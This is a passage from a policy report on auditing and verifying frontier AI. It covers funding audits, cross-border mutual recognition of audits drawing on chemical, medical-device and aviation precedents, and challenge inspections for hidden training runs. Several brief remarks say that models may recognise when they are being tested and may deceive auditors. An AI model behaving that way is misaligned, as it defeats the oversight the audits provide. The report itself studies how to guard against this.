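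Someone other than the audited developer could pay for the audit. Insurers have a financial interest in assessing the risk accurately, but only for damage up to the policy limit, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more. Business customers in sensitive sectors could also contribute. A levy on developers, administered by a regulator or an independent body, would most clearly separate payment from the choice of auditor. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise 500,000 dollars a year even from a company at the 500-million-dollar threshold, enough for an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these models, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

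The case for the present arrangement is reasonable for voluntary research, but much weaker when a government, and perhaps later a foreign government, is supposed to rely on the result. In its favour, the arrangement has produced some uncomfortable findings, including METR's. Developers also know which evaluators have the right skills, and they may be more open with people they have chosen.

A public authority could assign an auditor from an accredited list, and the developer could object on grounds of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. This would remove the developer's main source of influence without requiring the government to do the audit. Europe already has a publicly appointed pool of experts, to which it named 60 people in June 2026, according to The Next Web. But an authority with few technical staff may assign the wrong auditor, and one under political pressure may assign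 a lenient auditor to a national champion.

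## How one country accepts another country's audit

A developer that sells a frontier model in eight countries could face eight audits of it, in a field that has only a few hundred full-time specialists. If the countries accepted one another's audits, one audit might be enough. Whether they should do so depends on what they accept, who vouches for the auditor, and whether anyone else examines the model afterwards.

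### Three degrees of acceptance

Suppose an accredited auditor in country A finds that a model refuses 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Country A requires 95%, and country C requires 98%. The same finding can lead to three different outcomes in C:

- If the countries only share results for information, C's regulator reads the figure and decides for itself whether to repeat the test.
- If C accepts foreign assessments against its own rules, the auditor in A compares the result with C's limit and reports a failure. C relies on that report.
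- If C treats A's rules as equivalent, the model passes in C because it passed in A, although it would have failed under C's own limit.

Under trade agreements on product testing, countries usually accept each other's assessments but not each other's rules. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998. Its text, published by the American standards agency NIST (1998), excludes "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations". A German laboratory could test a product for the American market, but it had to apply American rules.

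Equivalence is a long way off for frontier AI, because few countries have detailed rules to compare. An auditor in Illinois mainly checks whether a company follows a safety framework it wrote itself. A foreign regulator could hardly declare this arrangement equivalent to its own rules without reading every framework. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then gradually explore mutual recognition of the results.

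### From approval to suspension

Suppose Brazil agrees that Japanese firms may audit frontier models against Brazilian rules. Japan names a designating authority, which approves the firms, monitors them and withdraws approval from those that fail to meet the requirements. An accreditation body, which may be private, examines each firm's staff, methods and independence.

Part of the 1998 agreement still works this way. American laboratories that want to assess radio equipment for the European market apply to NIST, according to its *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*. NIST accepts the accreditation programmes of two American bodies for this purpose. It nominates qualified applicants to the European Commission, which decides whether to list them. NIST then continues to monitor them.

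Brazil also needs a reason to trust the Japanese accreditor, so accreditors evaluate one another. In November 2000, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed an arrangement under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. Each agreed to recognise the laboratories that the others had accredited, subject to regular peer evaluation. The International Accreditation Forum ran a similar arrangement for organisations that certify management systems. These arrangements bind accreditors but not governments, which can still refuse the resulting certificates.

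Brazil and Japan then publish a list of approved auditors and the kinds of audit each may carry out. Under the 1998 agreement, a joint committee does this through formal decisions, which USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* lists. The approvals are narrow, and NIST has one checklist for laboratories that want to assess the EU's cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment and another for its common-charger rules. Approvals can also end with the rules they refer to. Every laboratory approved under an older European directive on electromagnetic interference lost that status when the directive expired on 20 April 2016. An AI agreement could likewise approve a firm to test cyber skills but not biological ones, and make it qualify again when the test methods change.

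Once a firm is on the list, Brazil accepts its reports without repeating the work, but it should keep the right to send an observer, question the Japanese authority or repeat a sample of the tests. Brazil can suspend acceptance of a firm's reports if that firm performs badly, or suspend the whole arrangement if Japan fails to supervise its auditors. The agreement should also settle what happens to models already on sale on the basis of a suspended auditor's report. It could let them stay on the market for 60 days while another firm repeats the most important tests, unless the regulator sees an immediate danger.

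### Chemical safety data

The most successful precedent covers chemicals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system in 1981. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice when it tests a chemical, every participating country must accept the data in its own assessment. Each country still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. According to the OECD, all 38 members and seven other countries take part.

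National authorities inspect the laboratories, and the countries check each other's authorities. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* describes how inspectors from other countries visit each national monitoring programme every ten years and report to a joint working party. A country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask for information about it. A company can notify the OECD if a country rejects a study it should have accepted. A separate 1997 decision lets non-members join in stages.

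The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* puts the net savings of its chemicals programme at about 309 million euros a year, against costs of 8.4 million. It also estimates that the programme spares about 32,700 laboratory animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Most of the money comes from pesticides. Companies introduce about 11 new ones a year, each needing test data that cost 21.5 million euros, or 236.5 million in total. They sell each pesticide in an average of 3.5 regions, and the OECD assumes that without the system each further region would reject 35% of the data:

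extra cost = 236.5 million × 2.5 further regions × 0.35 ≈ 207 million euros

The OECD was assessing its own programme, and the 35% figure comes from surveys of companies that benefit from it. If regulators would reject only 20%, the pesticide saving would fall to 118 million euros, but the programme would still save many times what it costs.

AI regulators could copy the chemicals system's division between data and decisions. A Brazilian regulator could accept a Japanese firm's measurements and still reach its own verdict on the model. However, the chemicals system depends on written test methods that give similar results everywhere, and frontier AI has no such methods. Unlike a chemical, an AI model can also change after the test and may recognise that it is being tested. The ten-year cycle of visits would also be much too slow, since ten years ago OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT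 model.

### The transatlantic agreement of 1998

The EU–US agreement covered six sectors, and results differed greatly between them. NIST still nominates American laboratories for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). Mutual recognition is relatively easy in these sectors because laboratories can measure radio signals against numerical limits.

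The US and the EU struggled to recognise each other's medical device assessments. *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a joint progress report involving the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), records that the two sides gave themselves three years from December 1998 to build confidence in each other's assessment bodies. In December 2001, neither was ready to list any, so they extended the period by two years. Over the next year, the FDA confirmed that one British and one German body met its criteria, and it took part in six joint audits of European manufacturers. At the end of that year, it was still asking the American bodies for information about their staff and management. The agreement's device annex appears never to have gone into ordinary use.

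Even on paper, it allowed the approved bodies to evaluate devices only in selected low- and medium-risk cases, though they could inspect the quality systems of companies making any class of device. By the same logic, governments might accept a foreign audit of how an AI company makes its safety decisions well before they accept a foreign judgment on whether its most capable model is safe.

The electrical safety annex ended in an open dispute, and in January 2003 the Council of the European Union (2003) suspended all the EU's obligations under it. Twenty years later, Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, was still proposing an agreement under which the American workplace-safety agency would recognise European laboratories for machinery. The agency required products in 37 categories to carry marks from laboratories it recognised.

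Mutual recognition eventually worked for pharmaceutical inspections. The original annex covered reports on whether factories followed good manufacturing practice (Federal Register, 1998). The US and the EU revised it in 2017, and by July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 countries then in the EU. Each side relies on the other's government inspectors, whereas the device annex would have relied on private bodies.

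The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2019) acknowledged that the 1998 agreement did not work properly in all sectors. The Commission wanted a new agreement, provided that public authorities on both sides effectively supervised the assessment bodies.

Consumer groups objected to such agreements from the start. *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), published by TACD, a transatlantic network of these groups, argued that the device annex shifted public duties to private bodies abroad and made it easier for industry to evade regulation. It also warned that binding two regulatory systems together makes both harder to improve. That last problem is especially serious for AI, because auditors may need a new test within weeks. An agreement should let any member add an urgent test immediately and explain it to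 the others afterwards.

### A single audit for medical devices

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States later tried a more modest approach, the Medical Device Single Audit Program. An approved organisation audits a manufacturer's quality system once and writes a report that all five regulators can use. Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2025) explains that the audit has to cover the requirements of every member country where the company sells its products. The regulators therefore don't have to agree on identical rules.

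FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* dates the programme's pilot from January 2014 to December 2016. The regulators wanted 330 manufacturers to take part but had recruited 45 by the halfway point, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reports that the programme covered 158 manufacturing sites when the pilot ended. Since one manufacturer can have several sites, at most 158 manufacturers had joined, less than half the target.

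Canada then made the single audit compulsory for most devices, and is still the only member to have done so. The programme has kept growing. Emergo by UL's *FDA Publishes CDRH International Harmonization Annual Assessment Fiscal Year 2025* counts 15 approved auditing organisations at the end of that fiscal year. According to MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, the FDA accepts the audit reports in place of routine inspections, while Brazil uses them to issue its own manufacturing certificates.

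Frontier AI could start in the same way, with one audit of a company's security and safety decisions and a short supplement for each country. Companies were slow to join the pilot, so they may not volunteer even for a scheme meant to save them work. At least one large market would probably have to require the audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely heavily on one another. The country where a manufacturer is based certifies a new aircraft, and other countries validate the certificate, concentrating on unusual features and differences between their own rules and the certifying country's. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on this since 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in turn lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work.

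One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Each time, a flight-control program called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Regulators elsewhere had relied on its certificate, so a flaw the FAA missed affected passengers in many countries.

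After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the EU grounded it one day before. The EU's aviation agency conducted its own review, including test flights, before approving the aircraft's return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. China waited until December 2021.

Aviation regulators kept relying on each other's certifications, which spared each country from certifying every aircraft from scratch, but they became more careful about what they accepted. For AI, a foreign regulator needs to know how much the auditor examined itself and how much it took from the developer. The regulator also needs the power to suspend a model immediately, without waiting for the country that approved the audit.

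### What AI law accepts today

Article 39 of the EU AI Act looks like the beginning of a system for accepting foreign audits. It allows an organisation in a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products before sale. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the organisation must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. It would assess products against European rules, so Article 39 does not treat foreign rules as equivalent.

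The Act uses notified bodies only for certain high-risk systems, including some biometric systems and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside assessment. Developers of general-purpose models answer to the AI Office instead, and no notified body certifies that a model fulfils the duties for systemic risk. An agreement with Canada under Article 39 could therefore allow a Canadian firm to certify a face-recognition system for the European market, but not a frontier model.

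The EU would need a new provision to give foreign audits of frontier models legal force, but the AI Office could use them informally much sooner. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the office could use a foreign audit to decide what those experts should examine first.

The laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU appear to have no clause that counts a filing or audit made for one of them as compliance with another. However, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting requirement that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow it then satisfies the state duty. No similar provision is known for audits.

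Companies can reuse much of their compliance work across jurisdictions. The same safety framework, with some additions, could serve in California, New York and the EU, and a company could also give its Illinois auditor an evaluation it commissioned under the European code of practice. For now, each authority would treat shared material only as information and reach its own conclusion.

### Joint tests by AI institutes

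Mutual recognition assumes that two competent auditors would reach roughly the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, has tested this assumption. Government bodies from nine countries and the EU founded the network in November 2024.

For the first exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, the tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text, and performance in several languages. Although all the teams had the same model, small differences in their methods and in how they set it up could affect the results.

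The second exercise, published in 2025, covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models for privacy violations, help with crime and other harms. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants also compared human reviewers with an automated judge, a language model that scores the answers, and found that the judge's reliability varied between languages. A model that passes a test in English can therefore fail the same test in Telugu, or appear to pass because the judge scored its answers wrongly.

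In a third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Because this kind of testing was new, they focused more on methods than on ranking the models.

The participants in these exercises were cooperative, and no licence or sale depended on the outcome, so commercial auditors may find it harder to agree. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a measure of flattery changed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question. Two auditors could easily phrase their prompts differently. They also require the scoring rule to stay constant between settings, since otherwise a change of judge can look like a change in the model.

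Two laboratories can use identical methods and still get different results by chance. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and each laboratory tests it on a separate random sample of 200, their results will often differ by up to 6 percentage points. With 2,000 requests each, the expected range shrinks to about 2 points. An agreement therefore has to state how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

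Governments can also test models together instead of taking each other's reports on trust. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so both governments saw the evidence first-hand. Joint testing takes more staff than mutual recognition, but it shows each government whether its partner is competent.

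### A portable audit record

An audit written for a company's board is difficult to use in another country. A regulator there needs a short, standard record that shows exactly what the auditor examined and when the conclusions stop being valid. The record below is for the model discussed earlier, which was audited in country A for sale in country C.

| Field | Example entry | Why country C needs it |
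|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2, with a hash of the weights for every copy on sale | To confirm that customers get the audited model |
| Safeguards | Filters and instructions as of 3 November, tested with filters on and off | To know what happens if someone gets past them |
| Tests | 3,000 runs of 12 tasks in English and Portuguese, with scoring rules and separate results for each setting | To repeat a sample and compare |
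| Access | Gray-box, with samples of training logs, and two requests refused | To see what the auditor could not examine |
| Assurance level | AAL-2 | To know how much deception the audit could detect |
| Auditor | Firm, lead auditor, accreditor, who appointed and paid them | To check competence and conflicts of interest |
| Conclusions | No reliable help with new cyberattacks, and one weakness in long conversations, since fixed and retested | To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
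| Confidential annex | Held by the authority in A, with two findings withheld for national security | To request details and see where the record has gaps |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its permissions change materially | To avoid relying on old results |

The World Internet Conference suggests recording the assessing body, the scope of testing, the remaining risks and the date of the next review. The record above adds the auditor's access and the assurance level from Brundage and colleagues.

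Retraining a model or compressing it to cut running costs changes its hash, and compression sometimes changes its behaviour as well. The record therefore has to list each compressed version, and the auditor should repeat the most important tests on each one. A regulator in C cannot inspect the copy on a server in B, so someone in B has to confirm that its hash matches the record.

Each audit record should have a number that regulators can look up in a shared online register, because a signed document cannot show whether its conclusions have since been suspended. If the developer gives the model access to new tools, the auditor marks the affected conclusions as suspended, and all eight countries see the change at the same time. The public could see the model's name, the auditor and the status, while the technical fields stay confidential.

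### What duplicate audits protect against

Eight states that want to accept one another's audits need 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 bilateral agreements, or a single common one. With 20 states, the number of bilateral agreements rises to 190. A common agreement is much simpler for developers, but one untrustworthy member can weaken it for everyone, and every amendment needs broad consent. To avoid these problems, states could admit members in steps, as the OECD does. A few states that trust one another could begin, and others could join after an inspection of their auditors.

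Reducing the number of audits also makes a serious flaw more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose each audit has a 20% chance of missing the flaw. If three audits are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Replacing them with one shared audit raises that chance to 20%.

Real audits are not fully independent of one another, because auditors use many of the same public tests, read the same company documents and hire from the same few organisations. They may also all use the same automated judge. As a result, a model that detects one audit may also detect the next.

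Suppose 10% of serious flaws are invisible to every auditor. If each auditor still misses 20% of serious flaws overall, each must miss about 11% of the remaining flaws.

| Number of audits | Chance that all miss the flaw, if independent | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 10.0% |

With the shared blind spot, the second audit nearly halves the risk, and the next six barely reduce it further. Nobody has measured the assumed 10%, and a different value would change the exact figures but not this pattern. Another audit therefore reduces the risk more if it uses a different method than if it repeats the same one. If the first auditor tests the model before release, the second could study how it behaves in ordinary use, or look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests.

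The shortage of specialists is a better argument for sharing audits than the expense, since even eight AAL-1 audits would cost less than 4% of the compute bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose an audit occupies ten specialists for three months, and ten companies each release two models a year. If eight countries each require their own audit, the work would occupy 400 specialists full-time, about as many as the field has. Two audits per model would occupy 100. A common agreement should therefore require one full audit and a smaller second examination by a team that the developer did not choose.

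### Lenient auditors, local rules and secret findings

If every country accepts every accredited auditor, a developer can choose the most lenient one. Suppose auditors in seven countries miss 10% of serious flaws and those in the eighth miss 40%. If all developers go to the eighth country, its standard effectively applies everywhere. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors. Having an authority assign the auditor would be more effective, provided the authority isn't itself competing for business.

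Accreditors could also measure leniency directly by giving auditors a model with ten planted flaws, just as testing laboratories routinely receive samples whose contents the organiser already knows. An auditor who misses 40% of flaws has about a 62% chance of missing at least four of the ten, compared with about 1% for an auditor who misses 10%. A yearly test would probably expose the auditor who misses 40% within two years. Random re-audits would work less well because, with only 20 frontier audits a year, re-auditing one in ten would cover only two.

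Countries need national supplements to the common audit to cover their own languages and laws. Kenya could accept the common findings on cyberattacks and ask for extra tests in Kiswahili, and the EU could add questions about its copyright rules. Developers need a limit on these additions, since eight long supplements would amount to eight audits. Each country should have to explain why the common audit doesn't cover its question. A country should not be able to reject sound findings on biological risk just because the model breaks its rules on political speech. It can keep the model off its market under those rules and still share the safety evidence.

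Findings about national security are the hardest to exchange. A should at least note in the record that something is missing, which dangers it tested for, and whether it found a serious problem. A few officials from C with the necessary clearance could read more on A's premises. If A will not provide even the information in the record, C should treat the question as untested and ask the developer for access to run its own tests.

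Secrecy can also hide a conflict of interest. If a government discovers a weakness in a model that a rival's ministries use, its intelligence service may prefer to exploit the weakness rather than report it. The medical device annex of 1998 required each side to warn the other of an immediate danger to public health, and an AI agreement should contain a similar duty. That duty would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service, so states should keep enough technical staff to test the models their governments depend on.

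## Challenge inspections on evidence of concealment

Auditors and routine inspectors visit sites that a developer or its government has agreed to let them enter. A state that suspects a hidden training run in another country's warehouse needs a right to have the building inspected before the owner can empty it. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave one another such a right in the 1990s, and their procedure is the most detailed precedent for AI inspections.

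### The chemical weapons procedure

Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows any member to request an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. Members should first try to settle doubts by asking each other questions, which the other side must answer within ten days, but they may request an inspection at any time.

The requesting state writes to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, and to its 41-member Executive Council. The request must describe the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. Most of the deadlines below come from Part X of the verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

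| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| 12 hours after the request | Last moment for the Council to stop the inspection |
| 12 hours before the team arrives | The inspected state learns which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival in the country | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
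| 36 hours after arrival | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access to the site |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team leaves, unless the host agrees to an extension |
| 72 hours after the team's return | Preliminary report |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report |

The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping one takes the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31. The requesting and inspected states cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members have to vote against the inspection, so nine abstentions are enough to let it go ahead.

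A host that uses every deadline can keep inspectors out for 120 hours, or five days, after it receives notice. It gets 12 hours' notice before they land, 36 hours to bring them to the perimeter and another 72 hours to argue about where the perimeter should run. At most declared sites the wait is much shorter, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

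During the wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They can log and photograph traffic, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and take samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate access room by room. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to the suspicion. The final report contains the facts and the team's assessment of how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host violated the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it finds abuse, it can consider making that state pay some of the cost.

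### Why no state has used it

No state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after it took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No later request is known.

One possible reason is that the threat of inspection deters violations. The OPCW's 2022 *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* describes challenge inspections as a key deterrent. Syria is strong evidence against this. Concerns about the completeness of its declaration became pressing in 2014, but nobody requested a challenge inspection. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog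 facing budget crisis* (2026).

Politics explains more of states' reluctance to request challenge inspections. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, note that a request amounts to an open accusation, and that some governments call it a measure of last resort. They also mention the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus and the possible link to sanctions. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear of a retaliatory request. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

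States have also used less confrontational methods. After a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to help identify the poison but did not request an inspection in Russia. The Director-General negotiated special missions with the Syrian government, and these could start without a formal accusation but depended on Syrian cooperation. Trapp and Tang report that the number of gaps in Syria's declaration had not fallen by 2021. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites.

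An AI agreement would offer fewer alternatives to challenge inspections. After a chemical attack, Britain could invite experts to examine the victims and residue on its own soil, but a hidden training run leaves nothing to examine in the country worried about it. So if states are as reluctant to request AI inspections as chemical ones, most hidden runs will go undetected.

Even a willing state might find the inspectorate unprepared. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not told it where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had not provided any information on radio frequencies for the inspection team. Tucker's workshop used a fictional case in which the OPCW needed to send 30 inspectors, but two airlines had only ten seats each on their daily flights, so getting everyone there would have taken two days.

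Money is a more immediate problem. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget and announced that it would pause operational activities in December. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes the shortfall largely to the United States, which had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. The largest contributors to an AI inspectorate would probably include the states with the most data centres to inspect, so the inspectorate needs a reserve that no single government can withhold.

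### Nuclear precedents

The IAEA can request a special inspection on its own initiative. In North Korea, its inspectors took samples that suggested the country had undeclared plutonium. The agency asked for access to two sites that seemed to contain nuclear waste, first trying an informal visit because that would be "less dramatic than a special inspection". It made a formal request on 9 February 1993, but North Korea refused access.

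The IAEA's governing board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after the request, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The board did not have to prove that the sites contained nuclear waste, because North Korea had broken its agreement by refusing the inspection. But the finding didn't get inspectors into the sites, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

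Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, counts only one other attempt at a special inspection, in Romania in 1992. The new Romanian government asked for that inspection after discovering secret research by the former regime. Since one host requested inspection and the other refused it, the two cases provide very little evidence about how a reluctant but law-abiding state would behave.

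Two other nuclear treaties handle the decision to inspect quite differently.

| Arrangement | Who can ask | Vote | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | 31 of 41 to stop | No request by July 2025 |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | None to request, though the board can demand urgent action | Accepted by Romania, refused by North Korea |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Any member | 30 of 51 to start | Treaty not in force |
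| New START | The United States or Russia | None, within a yearly quota | Treaty expired in February 2026 |

Under the test-ban treaty, the council would have 96 hours to decide whether to approve an inspection. If 20 members voted for it, 15 voted against and 16 abstained, it would not take place. Under a rule like the one in the chemical weapons treaty, the same vote would let the inspection proceed, because stopping it would take 39 of the 51 votes.

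New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The inspections were routine because neither side had to produce evidence or accuse the other, but they covered only declared sites. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

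### How strong a suspicion has to be

Suppose that 1% of suspected sites conceal a training run. A signal, such as unexplained electricity use, appears at 80% of the sites with a hidden run and at 5% of the innocent ones. The signal looks convincing, but most of the sites it points to are innocent, because there are so many more innocent sites to begin with. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × detection rate / false-alarm rate

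The old odds are 1 to 99, and the signal multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The new odds are 16 to 99, a probability of 16 / 115, or about 14%. A second independent signal of the same quality raises the odds to 256 to 99, a probability of about 72%.

| Signals required | Sites flagged out of 1,000 | Hidden runs among them | Probability at each flagged site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 8 | 14% |
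| 2 | 9 | 6 | 72% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 98% |

Ten of the 1,000 sites conceal a training run. If inspectors need two signals of concealment instead of one, they inspect nearly 50 fewer sites but miss between one and two more hidden runs. If they need a third, they spare only a few more innocent sites and miss another run, so two signals look like a reasonable requirement.

This depends on the signals being independent. Electricity records and infrared images are not, because a cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. If half the innocent sites that trigger the first signal also trigger the second, two signals raise the probability only to about 21%. The result also depends on what share of suspected sites conceal a run. If one in 1,000 does, two independent signals give a probability of about 20%. Nobody has measured any of these rates for hidden training runs, so a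 treaty should not require a particular probability.

An agreement could define credible evidence by setting out what a request for inspection should contain. The request should name the site, the period and the duty that the inspected state may have broken. It should include at least two kinds of evidence that don't share an innocent explanation, and explain why the obvious innocent explanations don't fit. The inspectorate should be able to check at least one kind without relying on the requesting state.

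The warehouse in the first example would qualify. Cryptocurrency mining could explain the warehouse's electricity use but not the deliveries of undeclared AI chips, and a reseller storing the chips there could explain the deliveries but not the electricity use. A rival company's complaint would not be enough by itself, but it might justify checking the electricity records.

The threshold for an inspection also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a hidden run does 20 times as much harm as a needless inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a hidden run exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If inspectors find only half the runs they look for, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. A single signal would be enough in both cases. The argument for requiring two signals is political, because a treaty that sends inspectors to 50 innocent sites to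 find eight hidden runs will probably lose members. A single signal could still justify a formal question to the host government, but the question would also warn anyone hiding a run. A state with strong evidence should therefore be free to skip the question, as states can under the chemical weapons treaty.

Intelligence agencies may not want to share what they know. In Tucker's fictional case, a doctor reports that a worker told her a chemical plant was making "gas warfare agents", and she describes him in detail. If the request for an inspection included that description, all the governments on the Council would see it, and one of them might pass it to the worker's employer. A few inspectorate staff could examine the original material in a secure room and tell the council only whether it supported the request. The requesting government would still have to trust those staff, and the council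 would have to trust their judgement.

### Who decides, and what happens by default

For AI, a challenge inspection should go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Many states buy their chips, cloud computing or AI services from the United States or China and would rather not vote on an inspection of either. Their abstentions would protect the suspected state if an inspection needed votes to start, but not under this rule.

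The best argument for requiring a vote before an inspection starts is that it gives the inspection more authority. A government may find it harder to turn away a team that 30 states have voted to send than one sent by a single rival. But building that majority takes time and warns the suspect. The council could instead let the inspection begin automatically and hold a vote of support while the team travels.

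A quota would also help. If each state could request two inspections a year without accusing anyone, a request would be less of a diplomatic event, and governments might get used to making them. However, a state that wanted to cheat could set up a few suspicious but harmless warehouses to use up its rivals' quotas, so requests that meet the evidence requirement should not count towards the quota.

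### A faster clock for software

The deadlines for chemical weapons inspections would give an AI developer far too much time to hide a model. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 1 terabyte. Sending a copy abroad over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, and the chemical rules give the host up to five days before it must let inspectors in. If the developer has encrypted the file, it could make the weights unreadable even faster by destroying the key. An employee could also carry the weights out on a drive, since the chemical rules don't let inspectors search people who leave.

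Chemical inspectors can wipe a surface or take a soil sample and send it to one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. A deleted model leaves nothing for such samples to detect, but the machines that trained it are much harder to remove. A cluster of 16,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months, fills about 2,000 servers of eight chips each. At roughly 130 kilograms per server, the equipment weighs 260 tonnes. Inspectors at the gate would see trucks carrying it away, and satellite images might show them too.

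Inspectors can expect to find the hardware even if the software is gone. But the same chips can be used to train a model or to run one for customers, so finding them shows only that a large training run was possible. Finding a nerve agent in a chemical plant, by contrast, is itself strong evidence of a violation.

An AI agreement should require records to be preserved from the moment the host receives notice, and inspectors to be admitted within perhaps 24 hours of their arrival. A suspect could easily delete files in that time, so inspectors should begin with records that the suspect does not control. The electricity company has meter readings, the network provider has traffic volumes, and the chip maker has serial numbers and repair requests. If the host government is hiding its own training run, it may control some of these companies, though probably not a foreign chip maker.

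### Inside the data centre

The inspectors first secure the machine logs, job schedules and storage. They could copy these records onto sealed drives that stay on the premises under two locks, one for the team and one for the host. Computers delete some logs automatically after a few days, so the operator has to turn off automatic deletion. If the site serves customers, the team should not simply disconnect it. Shutting down 16,000 chips for 84 hours would cost about $2.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, and it might cut off service to hospitals.

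Other inspectors count the chips and compare serial numbers with sales records. At two minutes per server, five pairs of inspectors would need about 13 hours to check 2,000 servers. They also check whether the cabling provides the fast connections that a large training run needs.

Inspectors can check the operator's account against power records. A cluster of this size draws about 22 megawatts, so if the operator claims it has been running for only 30 days, the electricity bill should show roughly 16,000 megawatt-hours. A bill for 98,000 megawatt-hours over the past six months would mean that the claim is false or that something else in the building uses a great deal of power. Inspectors could use the bill to decide which months of logs to request, though it would not show that the chips had trained a model.

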